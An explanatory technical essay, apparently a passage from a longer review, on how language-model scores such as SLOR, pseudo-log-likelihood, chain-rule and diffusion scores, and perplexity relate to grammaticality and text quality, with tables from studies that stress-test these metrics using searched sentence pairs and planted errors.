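A pair of sentences in the paper shows why one might want SLOR. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but a sentence about Cordelia is much less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers and one token per word, that a model gives the first a log-probability of −38 and the second −34, and that the log-frequencies of their words add up to −50 and −40. The difference between these sums is mostly because "Cordelia" is rare. Dividing the log-probabilities by length doesn't change the ranking, as both sentences have six words. SLOR is (−38 + 50) / 6 = 2 for the first and (−34 + 40)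 / 6 = 1 for the second, so the grammatical sentence scores higher.

On real sentences, SLOR and the average log-probability did better than the other three, so dividing by length helps somewhat, but neither got past 0.75. Word frequency is a crude stand-in for the probability of a message, since a sentence of only common words can still say something nobody would say. The researchers also point out that one could pick sentences to defeat a correction. For example, a score that gives credit for rare words would rank ungrammatical sentences with only rare words above grammatical ones with only common words. An automatic search could presumably find such cases, much as it found the rewrites.

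*FreqBLiMP* (2026) generates BLiMP-style pairs at set levels of word frequency, which controls for frequency in advance instead of correcting for it afterwards.

### Cold water, cold tears and cold laptops

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) have since made a stronger version of the critics' case in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They changed the endings of 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", in four ways each. In this example, "cold beer" is less common but fine, "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is odd in meaning, and "cold laptops" makes no sense. If probability reflects grammar in particular, "water cold" should lower the sentence's probability the most.

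All eight models gave sentences like the one about laptops a lower probability than the ungrammatical ones. Seven models gave the tears type about the same probability as the ungrammatical type, and the eighth gave it a lower one. The study used only one kind of grammatical error, reversed word order, so other errors might lower the probability more. But the results are enough to show that a drop in probability doesn't by itself identify its cause.

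The message-and-grammar framework doesn't require a grammatical error to lower a sentence's probability more than an unlikely message does. The sentence with "water cold" still conveys the original message with one error, while the sentence with "cold laptops" is grammatical but has a message that almost nobody would want to express.

The critics compare the pair method to judging how salty a dish is by a taster's facial expression. A grimace may mean too much salt, but it could equally mean too much oregano. If the dishes differ only in salt, grimaces will match the salt, and someone might wrongly conclude that grimaces are a salt detector. This is a good objection to judging grammar from a single score, but a weaker one to minimal pairs. If two dishes differ only in salt, a grimace at one of them shows that the taster noticed the salt. It can't show whether the taster thinks of salt as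 a separate thing or merely dislikes the dish.

Two recent studies looked inside language models for a representation of grammaticality separate from probability. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to distinguish 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On unpaired BLiMP sentences, which it had not seen in training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.79 across six open models, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for average log-probability from the same models. Probability did better than the classifier on pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as an actor winning an award or a battle.

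For each of 25 models, Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, averaged the activations for grammatical sentences and, separately, for ungrammatical ones. They then sorted new sentences by where they fell on the line between the two averages. This separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences across many kinds of error, and plausibility and the other properties they tested couldn't fully explain the separation.

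These results count against the view that models have no representation of grammar separate from likelihood, although an AUC of 0.79 is still well short of reliable judgment and the classifiers needed labelled examples. The results also don't justify using perplexity to measure fluency, because perplexity is calculated only from the probabilities. Based on the averages in the laptop study, a text generator that reverses its adjectives and nouns could get a better perplexity score than one that writes grammatical nonsense, so a researcher who treats low perplexity as a sign of good syntax would rank the two correctly only by luck or for the wrong reason.

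### What this means for the rewrites

Nobody appears to have applied this framework to the rewritten sentences, so the following is an interpretation and not a result. Few of the rewrites are minimal pairs, which means that the message rarely cancels. For an original with message m and a rewrite whose nearest message is m′, the difference in log-probability is roughly

log P(m) − log P(m′) + the cost of any errors in the rewrite

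Replacing "understand" with "kiss" in the sentence about boys adds no error, so the last term is zero, and the disagreement between RoBERTa and the raters is entirely about the message.

"There is rich finds from the Bronze Age" contains a grammatical error, but it also differs in meaning from the original sentence, which was about missing guns. BERT gave the two sentences almost equal scores, which has at least two possible explanations. The error might not have affected the score, or it might have lowered the score while the change of subject raised it by about the same amount, because ancient finds are a likelier subject than missing guns.

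Correcting the rewrite would tell these apart. "There are rich finds from the Bronze Age" has the same message as the rewrite and no error, so the two form a proper minimal pair. With the original and the rewrite both at about −48.5, the corrected sentence could come out in either of these ways (its scores are invented):

| Score of the corrected sentence | Change due to the message | Change due to the error |
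|---|---|---|
| −48.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| −43.5 | +5.0 | −5.0 |

In the first case, BERT's score fails to penalize the error. In the second, it does penalize the error, so any mistake is in the probability BERT assigns to the subject matter. The check needs no new raters and only one extra score per rewrite. It won't work for every rewrite, because some have no obvious correction. For example, it is hard to tell what "We either wish for it or ourselves do" was meant to express, and the framework's assumption that errors are rare and small does not hold for it.

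The raters' choices also combine grammar with other influences, because their instructions asked about likelihood, and an ungrammatical sentence can be more likely than a grammatical one. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common agreement error, but Wang and colleagues think people almost certainly produce it more often than a long, correct sentence about the same key being too rusty for its keyhole. A rater who chose the sentence with the error would be judging likelihood well, but the choice wouldn't show which sentence the rater considered grammatical.

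A disagreement between a model and the raters therefore can't show by itself whether the model hasn't learned a rule of English or poorly predicts what people talk about. Researchers could ask a second group of raters which sentence is better English, regardless of meaning. If this group were split over "kiss" and "understand" but still rejected "There is rich finds", the model's disagreement with the original raters would be about meaning in the first case and at least partly about grammar in the second.

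## Two ways of scoring the same masked model, set against each other

A masked model such as BERT predicts hidden words but does not directly assign a probability to a sentence, so a rule has to combine its word predictions into a score. When the model disagrees with raters, the mistake could come from that rule rather than the network. Golan and colleagues tested this by giving two copies of the same network different scoring rules and searching for sentences on which the copies disagreed. The copies make identical predictions for any hidden word, so only the rules can explain the disagreement.

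### The two rules

The pseudo-log-likelihood, which Salazar and colleagues did much to popularise, hides one token at a time and leaves all the others visible:

PLL(s) = Σ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens in s)

The sum runs over every token wₜ in the sentence s. For a sentence of eight tokens, the model makes eight predictions, each based on the other seven tokens.

The main experiment used the chain-rule score for masked models. All eight words start hidden, and the program fills them in one at a time in a random order, so each word's log-probability depends only on the words already filled in. The score is the sum of the eight log-probabilities, averaged over 100 orders.

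The total varies with the order. For RoBERTa on natural sentences, the standard deviation across orders was about 6% of the average, or about 3 for a sentence that scores −50. An average over 100 orders is therefore still uncertain by roughly 0.3. RoBERTa scored "never kiss boys" only 0.13 higher than "never understand boys", so a different random set of orders could have reversed the ranking, unless the program used the same orders for both sentences.

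Words of several tokens need extra care. If a tokenizer splits "beehive" into "bee" and "hive", the chain-rule score hides both pieces, fills them in one after the other, and averages over the two possible orders:

log P(beehive) = ½ [log P(bee | hive hidden) + log P(hive | bee)] + ½ [log P(hive | bee hidden) + log P(bee | hive)]

Suppose the four terms are −8, −2, −9 and −0.5. The two orders then total −10 and −9.5, and the word's score is their average, −9.75. Golan and colleagues also limited the predictions to fillers that would leave the sentence exactly eight words long.

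### Thirty raters and 120 pairs

On the random pairs of ordinary sentences from the main experiment, the pseudo-log-likelihood predicted people's choices at least as well as the chain-rule score, and it takes about a hundredth of the computation. It would have been the sensible choice based on those results alone.

For the follow-up, the search wrote 40 pairs for each of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with the two rules preferring opposite sentences in every pair. Thirty raters judged all 120 pairs. For each of the three models, the chain-rule score agreed with the raters considerably better, and the difference was statistically significant. These are some of the worst failures of the pseudo-log-likelihood:

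| Model | Sentence | Pseudo-log-likelihood | Chain-rule score | Raters who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | I found so many in things and called | −55.14 | −55.89 | 30 |
| BERT | Khrushchev schizophrenic so far disproportionately goldfish fished alone | −22.84 | −162.31 | 0 |
| ELECTRA | And diplomacy is more people to the place | −62.81 | −47.33 | 30 |
| ELECTRA | Brezhnev ingenuity disembarking Acapulco methamphetamine arthropods unaccompanied Khrushchev | −34.00 | −230.97 | 0 |
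| RoBERTa | Sometimes what looks and feels real to you | −36.58 | −51.61 | 30 |
| RoBERTa | Buying something breathes or crawls aesthetically to decorate | −9.78 | −110.27 | 0 |

The two rules give BERT's first sentence almost the same score, but they disagree on how the Khrushchev sentence compares with it. Under the pseudo-log-likelihood, the Khrushchev sentence scores 32 higher, which would make it about 100 trillion times as probable. Under the chain rule, it scores 106 lower. Many of the mistakes on originals and rewrites were near-ties, but these differences are clearly larger.

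The search looks for the largest disagreements, so if one rule has a single big weakness, most of the 40 pairs may result from it. The follow-up therefore shows that the pseudo-log-likelihood can fail badly, but it gives much weaker evidence about which rule would be better with that weakness fixed.

### Pieces that predict each other

Golan and colleagues blame long words that are split into several tokens. In the "beehive" example, the pseudo-log-likelihood predicts each piece only with the other visible. It adds these two easy terms, −2 and −0.5, so the word scores −2.5 instead of −9.75, as if it were about 1,400 times more probable.

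In the extreme case, a word splits into two pieces that occur in no other word, so each piece can be predicted with certainty from the other. If the word has probability p, its chain-rule score is log p in either order, because the first piece is as rare as the word and the second is then certain. Its pseudo-log-likelihood is 0, the highest possible score, however small p is. A string of eight such words would also have a pseudo-log-likelihood of 0. A search for sentences that score high under one rule and low under the other will therefore collect words like "Khrushchev" and "methamphetamine".

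Separate words can predict each other too, and Salazar and colleagues presented this as an advantage. Their example is "San Francisco":

| | "San" | "Francisco" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, left to right | −7.749 | −0.944 | −8.693 |
| RoBERTa, pseudo-log-likelihood | −0.006 | −1.000 | −1.006 |

GPT-2 gives "San Francisco" a low score mostly because few texts begin with "San". RoBERTa's score reflects only how well the two words fit together. Salazar and colleagues argue that this is closer to fluency, which is reasonable for speech recognition. If somebody said "San Francisco", the rarity of the name is no reason to transcribe something else. In their test on clean recordings, adding RoBERTa's pseudo-log-likelihood lowered the word error rate to 5.05%, compared with 5.30% for GPT-2's log-probability. But Golan's raters were asked which sentence they were more likely to encounter,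 which depends heavily on rarity.

Predicting words from the other words in the sentence may also have contributed to the failures in the follow-up. One of RoBERTa's failures, "Buying something breathes or crawls aesthetically to decorate", has only one long word. Its total of −9.78 is an average probability of about 29% per word, so the short words must have been easy to predict as well. Another, "Stravinsky cupboard nanny contented burglar babysitting unsupervised bathtub", is gibberish, but several of its words could come from the same story. The explanation about pieces of words fits BERT's and ELECTRA's examples better than these two.

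### Hiding the rest of the word

In *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, Kauf and Ivanova (2023) found the same flaw without a search. In their example, "The traveler lost the souvenir", BERT's tokenizer splits the last word into "so", "uven" and "ir". A souvenir is a fairly surprising thing to lose, but "so" is easy to guess when "uven" and "ir" are visible.

Their correction hides the target piece and all later pieces of the same word:

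corrected PLL(s) = Σ log P(piece | all other words, earlier pieces of the same word)

They also tried hiding the whole word for every prediction. The table shows which pieces remain visible under each rule, with invented log-probabilities in brackets:

| Piece to predict | Original rule | Corrected rule | Whole word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | uven, ir (−0.10) | none (−7.0) | none (−7.0) |
| uven | so, ir (−0.05) | so (−2.0) | none (−9.0) |
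| ir | so, uven (−0.10) | so, uven (−0.1) | none (−6.0) |
| Total | −0.25 | −9.1 | −22.0 |

The original rule scores "souvenir" as if the model would guess it 78% of the time. The corrected rule, which applies the chain rule from left to right within each word, lowers the figure to about 1 in 9,000. Hiding the whole word while scoring each piece gives about 1 in 3.6 billion, which is too low because "ir" is easy to predict once "so" and "uven" are known. Golan's treatment of "beehive" serves the same purpose as the corrected rule but averages over the possible orders of the pieces.

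Kauf and Ivanova compared the rules on 782 pairs of short, simple sentences about plausible and implausible events. BERT's tokenizer split about a fifth of the words. They ran three checks:

- **Length.** Longer sentences should be less probable on average. Under the original rule, sentences with more tokens tended to score higher. The corrected rule reversed this, in line with GPT-2.
- **Word frequency.** They put single words into a neutral frame, "My word is …", where common words should score higher than rare ones. The original rule greatly overrated the rare words, and the corrected scores followed frequency much more closely.
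- **Agreement with GPT-2.** BERT's original scores had a very low correlation with GPT-2's log-probabilities for the same sentences. The correction made it much higher.

Hiding the whole word also helped on all three, but slightly less on the last two. The effects were weaker in two larger collections of text, where BERT's tokenizer split only 8% of the words.

The correction does nothing about separate words that predict each other. "San" is still visible when the model predicts "Francisco", and vice versa. The correction should sharply lower the score of the Khrushchev sentence, but it might barely change the score of the one about buying something. Nobody seems to have tried it on the sentences from the follow-up, though the printed examples would be enough for a first check. Both repairs also leave a small advantage for long words, because three masks in a row raise the probability the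 model assigns to a three-piece word.

Kauf and Ivanova also tried hiding everything that comes later in the sentence, as GPT-2 does. This amounts to the chain-rule score with a single order, from left to right. On BLiMP, a collection of grammatical minimal pairs, the accuracy of the smaller BERT model fell to 58.7%, not far above guessing, and that of the smaller RoBERTa to 79.3%. BERT's training hides only 15% of the tokens, so the model is rarely trained to predict a word when most of the sentence is missing.

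The early steps of Golan's chain-rule score have the same problem, although a random order usually leaves some words visible on both sides. This problem could be why the pseudo-log-likelihood did slightly better on ordinary sentences. The pseudo-log-likelihood leaves out much of a word's rarity, but it uses the kind of prediction the model was trained to make.

### About one point on a benchmark

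The correction raised BLiMP accuracy for all four models that Kauf and Ivanova tested, by very little:

| Model | Original rule | Corrected rule | Whole word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 84.2% | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| BERT large | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| RoBERTa base | 85.4% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa large | 86.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |

A rule that scores "Khrushchev schizophrenic" above almost-English loses at most 1.3 points on BLiMP because the two sentences in each pair share nearly all their words. A long word that appears in both sentences raises both scores by a similar amount, so the inflation mostly cancels. This inflation can still decide a pair when the words that differ split into different numbers of pieces.

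Even so, a difference of 1.3 points matters. With the corrected rule, the smaller RoBERTa scores higher than the larger one does with the original rule, although the larger model has about three times as many parameters. The effect also varies by type of grammar. For the smaller RoBERTa, accuracy on words like "ever", which need a negative or similar context, rose from 81.0% to 84.4%, but accuracy on irregular word forms fell from 96.2% to 95.4%. The choice of rule could therefore change the conclusion of a paper that compares two masked models on one type of grammar.

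The benchmark and the search give different impressions because the search shows how large the error can get, while the benchmark shows how often it changes an answer on closely matched sentences. Most other uses fall in between. The original rule is probably safe for comparing two sentences that differ in one common word. It is a poor choice for comparing plain text with technical text, because technical terms often split into several pieces, which raises the score. Selecting text for a high pseudo-log-likelihood would repeat the search without a second rule to reveal the problem.

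### How researchers score these models now

The original rule is still widely used. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the standard evaluation software uses it to score masked models in BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. That paper's own masked model can give a probability for a whole word, so the paper hides and scores whole words instead. *CxMP* (2026), a set of minimal pairs about the meanings of grammatical constructions, cites Salazar and colleagues' rule and divides the score by the number of tokens. If CxMP uses the original rule, the division can further inflate the score of a sentence with a long word, because the word adds several terms close to zero and raises the average.

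*LongTail-Swap* (2025) is a more worrying case, because it tests knowledge of rare words, which tokenizers are especially likely to split. It hides one token at a time, on the grounds that scores were generally lower when more were hidden. If "scores" means the pseudo-likelihoods themselves, we would expect them to fall once the inflation is removed, so the drop is no reason to keep the original rule.

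Other researchers have adopted some form of correction. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, hid whole words after finding that hiding single tokens gave worse results. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian counterpart of BLiMP, also hides the later pieces of a word in its main score for a Romanian BERT model. *CardioLM* (2026) scores medical text with both the original rule and Kauf and Ivanova's. The corrected version comes from minicons, a free software library, so using it takes little extra work.

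For diffusion language models, the usual score mostly avoids the flaw. It hides each token with probability t, adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens, divides by t, and averages the result over t from 0 to 1. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that this is BERT's training objective averaged over every masking rate. The pseudo-log-likelihood corresponds to the lowest rates, where nearly all the other tokens are visible.

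The word whose two pieces can each be predicted from the other shows why the average helps. When one piece is hidden, the other is also hidden with probability t, so a hidden piece contributes t × log p on average. Averaging this over all values of t gives ½ log p. The two pieces together therefore contribute log p, as they do under the chain rule.

Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUEL* that the diffusion score equals the average log-probability over random orders of filling in the tokens. Golan's chain-rule score has the same form, apart from its special treatment of words. Turok and colleagues also explain a drawback that applies to both scores. The average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so each score is only a lower bound on the log-probability of producing the text in a random order. In the two-word toy language from *CONTESTS*,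 one order gave "y y" a probability of 0.81 and the other 0.01. A program that chose between the orders at random would write "y y" 41% of the time, but averaging the logarithms gives 9%.

*DUEL* instead uses a single order. Diffusion models usually fill in text by a fixed rule, such as taking the most confident position first. *DUEL* replays that rule on an existing text, inserts the real tokens, and adds up their log-probabilities, which gives the exact probability of the text under that procedure. For LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests rose from 54.3% with the usual score to 56.8% with the most-confident-first order and 58.5% with the left-to-right order. The left-to-right order that ruined BERT's scores worked best here, presumably because LLaDA's training covers every masking rate.

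Some researchers now use diffusion models to judge the quality of text. Lai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffScore*, average LLaDA's log-probabilities over many masking rates. With no further training of LLaDA, this average agreed with human ratings of translations slightly better than a similar metric based on GPT-2 Large did (average rank correlation 0.345 against 0.312). But LLaDA is about ten times as large, which alone could explain the difference. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) keeps the results for different masking rates separate, which in principle would expose a text that scores well only when almost none of it is masked.

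The pseudo-log-likelihood has also come back into use in tests of diffusion models, because it is faster to compute than the diffusion score. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-objective Language Models*, trained models on both left-to-right and diffusion objectives. For one of these models, the diffusion score took twelve hours to compute on their tests, while two versions of the pseudo-log-likelihood took two hours. The pseudo-log-likelihood also gave better results on four of the five tests they compared, including BLiMP, where the results were 65.2 and 56.5 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

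Samuel and Charpentier test two versions, one that hides only the target token and one that also hides the next five. They report whichever does better on each test, which slightly inflates the results. On BLiMP, hiding six tokens instead of one lowered the score from 65.2 to 60.3, but on a set of easy science questions it raised the score from 18.7 to 26.3. They suggest that the science answers contain more words that split into several tokens. They worry that hiding a single token underestimates the probability of such words, whereas Kauf and Ivanova found that it overestimates it. Hiding the following tokens is a reasonable remedy in either case, since it hides the later pieces of a split word. But it also hides the next few words, which may be why the BLiMP score fell. Kauf and Ivanova's rule hides only the rest of the word, so running it on the same models would help separate the two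 effects.

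## Perplexity and related metrics tested with planted errors

Searching for sentences that two scores rank differently can expose unexpected failures, but people then have to judge the results. Deliberately damaging good text avoids the need for human raters, because a metric is wrong if it gives the damaged text an equal or better score than the original. He et al. ran many such tests on metrics that rely on language models.

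Each test scores a set of human-written texts, applies one kind of damage to all of them, and scores them again. The metric fails if the damaged set does not score worse. If the damage comes in degrees, each further degree must lower the score further, so cutting off the last 20% of a text should lower the score more than cutting off the last 10%.

The tests cover three tasks. For open-ended writing, the good texts are 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens. For summarisation, they are summaries of 100 news articles. For translation, they are human translations of 1,000 German texts and 100 passages from Chinese talks. He and colleagues tested perplexity on the Wikipedia paragraphs, once with GPT-2 Large and once with RoBERTa Large, using the pseudo-log-likelihood. They print perplexities with a minus sign so that higher is better, but the figures below omit the sign, so lower is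 better.

Both perplexities passed the general tests, such as removing articles, swapping neighbouring words and negating sentences. But both rose very little when the end of a text was missing, and RoBERTa's rose little when whole sentences changed places. The clear failures came from tests that He and colleagues designed around known weaknesses of language models.

### Random strings of common phrases

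One such weakness is a bias towards word sequences that are frequent in the training text. He and colleagues collected the most frequent four-word sequences in the Wikipedia data and joined random picks from them into texts of 256 tokens. One example includes "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". They did the same with three-word sequences.

| Text | GPT-2 perplexity | RoBERTa perplexity |
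|---|---|---|
| Real Wikipedia paragraphs | 25.64 | 2.99 |
| Four-word sequences, 10 most frequent | 4.46 | 1.14 |
| Four-word sequences, 50 most frequent | 11.64 | 2.47 |
| Four-word sequences, 100 most frequent | 18.16 | 3.97 |
| Three-word sequences, 10 most frequent | 5.65 | 1.37 |
| Three-word sequences, 50 most frequent | 19.91 | 4.22 |
| Three-word sequences, 100 most frequent | 27.41 | 7.27 |

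The nonsense text scores much better than real paragraphs under both models when it draws on only ten sequences. Its advantage shrinks as the pool grows to include rarer sequences. Real text scores better under RoBERTa once the pool has 100 four-word sequences or 50 three-word ones, but under GPT-2 it does so only with 100 three-word ones.

Repetition explains part of the effect. A 256-token text holds about 64 four-word sequences, so each of the ten appears about six times. But with 100 sequences to choose from, most of those used appear only once, and GPT-2 still scores the text better than Wikipedia.

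He and colleagues explain the rest by the models' reliance on nearby words. In "in the middle of", GPT-2 gives "of" a higher probability than any of the three words before it, because those three words are enough to predict it. Only the start of each new phrase is hard to guess. Suppose the first word of every phrase has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each later word has 1 in 2 (both invented). The perplexities are then

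four-word phrases: (10,000 × 2 × 2 × 2)^(1/4) ≈ 17

three-word phrases: (10,000 × 2 × 2)^(1/3) ≈ 34

The text is worthless to a reader because its phrases don't connect, but this makes only one word in four hard to predict, and the easy words outweigh it in the average. With three-word phrases, one word in three is hard to predict, so the perplexity is higher.

The trick did not work on the metrics for translation and summarisation, presumably because random phrases have nothing to do with the source text.

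### Repeating the ending

For the repetition test, He and colleagues took the last four tokens of each paragraph and added 10, 20 or 30 more copies of them. Perplexity improved each time:

| Copies added | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 perplexity if the copies cost nothing | RoBERTa perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.81 | 21.8 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 15.48 | 14.4 | 2.24 |
| 20 | 10.70 | 10.5 | 2.02 |
| 30 | 8.08 | 8.2 | 1.87 |

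The third column is a rough estimate of what the perplexity would be if GPT-2 predicted every added token with certainty. The total log-probability would stay the same while the length grew from about 256 tokens to 256 + 4k for k copies, so the perplexity would be 21.81 raised to the power 256 / (256 + 4k). The measured values are close to this, so GPT-2 predicts the copies with near certainty, and the perplexity falls because almost the same total log-probability is divided by a greater length.

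BARTScore, which uses the log-probability of one text given another, has the same weakness because it also averages over tokens. In the version that predicts a summary from the article, real summaries scored −1.376 (closer to zero is better). Adding ten copies of the ending lowered the score to −1.486, as it should, but adding thirty raised it to −1.091, so a test that stopped at ten would have missed the problem.

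Submitting the whole article as its own summary scored even higher, at −0.368. When He and colleagues used the total log-probability instead of the average, the article scored −166 and the real summaries −83, which correctly ranks the summaries higher. But a total favours summaries that are too short.

### Evaluators that favour their own text

The models behind these metrics are often the same ones that people use to build text generators. To see whether this matters, He and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text and had them continue passages. They then scored the results with the unmodified GPT-2 models and with OPT-2.7b, a model from another family:

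| Model computing the perplexity | Text from GPT-2 Small | Text from GPT-2 Medium | Text from GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | **21.1** | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.2 | **17.5** | 19.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 22.9 | 18.6 | **15.0** |
| OPT-2.7b | 24.2 | 19.1 | **17.2** |

GPT-2 Small and Medium each gave the lowest perplexity to text from the generator built on the same model. OPT gave the lowest perplexity to text from the largest generator, which fits the usual expectation that larger models write better. GPT-2 Large did too, but that generator is built on GPT-2 Large, so the result could be due to text quality, the shared model or both.

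No people rated these texts, so the expected order is only an assumption. The warning holds without it because GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium rank different sets first among the same three sets of text. At least one of the models must be wrong, as with a controversial pair. Anyone can run this check by computing perplexity with a second model.

The effect was even clearer for BARTScore. He and colleagues built summarisers from two sizes of BART and two sizes of T5, a similar model, and scored the summaries with all four models. Each summariser scored best under the model it was built from. This is not very surprising, because the summarisers searched for outputs they considered highly probable, and the metric then gave higher scores to outputs that were highly probable under the same kind of model.

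Agreement between evaluators is much weaker evidence than disagreement. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) scored the output of two diffusion language models, DiDi-Instruct and MDLM, with GPT-2 Large and the far more recent Qwen3-8B. The two evaluators agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.98), and both gave DiDi-Instruct the lower perplexity in all eight comparisons, by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7. But an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade the texts, gave MDLM the higher quality score in seven comparisons and tied the two in the eighth. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, a problem that replacing GPT-2 with a newer evaluator would not have revealed.

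### Newer tests of perplexity

Deliberately damaged text can still score well under GPT-2 Large. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) damaged collections of 512 web texts, each 1,024 tokens long. They also measured entropy, which rises when a text's tokens are more varied and which researchers report as a safeguard against repetition.

| Collection | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
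| Real texts | 15.14 | 5.443 |
| One passage copied 512 times | 6.43 | 5.735 |
| Texts that start again halfway through | 4.63 | 5.264 |
| Unrelated passages joined together, chosen for low perplexity | 11.51 | 5.596 |
| A mixture of repetitive and randomly joined texts | 11.32 | 5.437 |

All four damaged collections have a better perplexity than the real texts, and none has a suspicious entropy. *RangeSWA*, for example, marks results with an entropy below 5 as low in diversity, and no row here falls below 5. Its count of repeated four-word sequences should catch the texts that start again, but probably not the joined passages.

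In the mixture, the texts joined at random had a perplexity of 22.16 by themselves, worse than real text, so GPT-2 does penalise a sudden change of subject. The penalty was no longer visible when Jiang and colleagues took the passages from the 5% of texts that GPT-2 predicted most easily.

A passage copied 512 times is a different problem, because each copy is good text and only comparing the copies reveals the fault. Amin and colleagues proved that no pair of scores computed on one text at a time can solve it. A generator's average score is a weighted average of the scores of its texts, so the best possible trade-offs between two such scores can be reached with one text or a mix of two. A program that produces only two well-chosen texts can therefore match any other generator on both scores. This applies to both perplexity and an LLM judge that grades texts separately.

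*Hacking Generative Perplexity* contains the closest recent counterpart to the test with common phrases. One of its untrained generators joins five-token phrases drawn from the 5,000 most frequent. Its perplexity was 60.7, far worse than the 17.1 for real web text, which fits the earlier finding that the trick works less well as the phrases get rarer. But it still beat five of the twelve trained generators it was compared with. A cruder generator, which cycles through a list of the most common tokens, reached perplexities between 4.7 and 7.1 with suitable list lengths.

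Perplexity was more useful for comparing the trained generators with each other. Nine people compared 35-word extracts from the twelve generators, and the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.66 between their ratings and perplexity. The correlation was 0.67 for the LLM judge that the paper recommends instead. The extracts were too short to reveal much repetition, and 300 comparisons are only enough to sort the generators into rough tiers. Still, the result is evidence that perplexity can rank ordinary systems reasonably well. Its largest error was on the trained generator with the lowest perplexity, which people ranked ninth.

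The LLM judges had a clear advantage on the untrained generators. Three of the four judges ranked every untrained generator below every trained one.

Lower perplexity can also accompany better text. Amin and colleagues made MDLM's choice of words less random, which cut its perplexity from 107 to 22 at the largest number of steps. All five LLM judges rated the new output higher on average. Similarly, *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) planted events that contradict a story, which raised the perplexity of the affected sentence in every model tested. That test compares one sentence in two contexts, so most of what affects perplexity stays the same, as in a minimal pair.

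A single mistake is much harder to detect in a long text. An error that makes a text 10,000 times less probable raises perplexity by a factor of 2.5 if the text has ten tokens, but by less than 1% if it has 1,000. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a wide class of transformers. If such a model can confidently copy strings of any length, there is another string that it copies wrongly, even though the correct answer's average log-perplexity is almost as low. Tests with Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend.

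Another experiment tested whether perplexity picks out the more accurate version of a small model during training. The model had to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. On strings as long as those in training, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings eight times as long as the longest in training, the correlation was positive, so lower perplexity went with lower accuracy. This can happen because a model that is usually right but very confident when wrong can have a worse perplexity than a hesitant model that is right less often.

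### Text more predictable than human writing

Fluent machine-written text can also have lower perplexity than human writing, even without the obvious faults of the earlier examples. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), a system meant to make AI text sound human produced text with a GPT-2 perplexity of 9.03, compared with 23.69 for the human reference texts. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had current models rewrite personal stories. GPT-5.4 lowered their GPT-2 perplexity from 22.8 to 17.7, while Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered it by less.

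Newer evaluators show the same tendency. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared human passages with versions written by Llama 2 across 12 collections. Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave the Llama 2 versions a lower average perplexity in every collection. Qwen3 and Llama 2 come from different developers, so using an evaluator from a different model family does not remove the advantage.

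These results mean that a perplexity below that of human writing is not evidence of better quality, though they don't prove that the machine-written text is worse. Among 8,005 conference papers, *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) even found slightly higher ratings for papers with higher perplexity. The correlation was as low as 0.03 for some models, which is far too weak to judge a particular paper by.

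LLM judges may share some of this bias toward predictable text. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that they give higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, whoever wrote it. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), the judge's ratings for all 11 qualities measured fell as perplexity rose. This is reasonable for fluency, but less so for originality and surprise, which were also among the 11.

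It is less clear whether familiarity explains why judges favour their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs with similar perplexity. Among the most predictable outputs, judges still clearly favoured their own on programming tasks but hardly did so on health questions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that changing only the stated author of a text changed its score, which familiarity can't explain because the text is the same.

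Some of the reported bias may actually be uncertainty in the judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to this uncertainty. The GPT-2 result is simpler because perplexity measures familiarity directly.

### Planted errors and searched ones

A planted error shows why a metric failed. If thirty copies of a phrase improve a score, repetition is the cause, and a developer knows what to fix. The rewrites that raters compared with real sentences did not isolate a cause, because several words had usually changed at once.

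But a test with planted errors finds only the faults that someone thought to look for. He et al. used RoBERTa's pseudo-log-likelihood throughout and found that it scores repetitive text too highly. They missed its inflated scores for long words that split into several tokens, because none of their tests planted such words. Golan's team found these inflated scores in their search.

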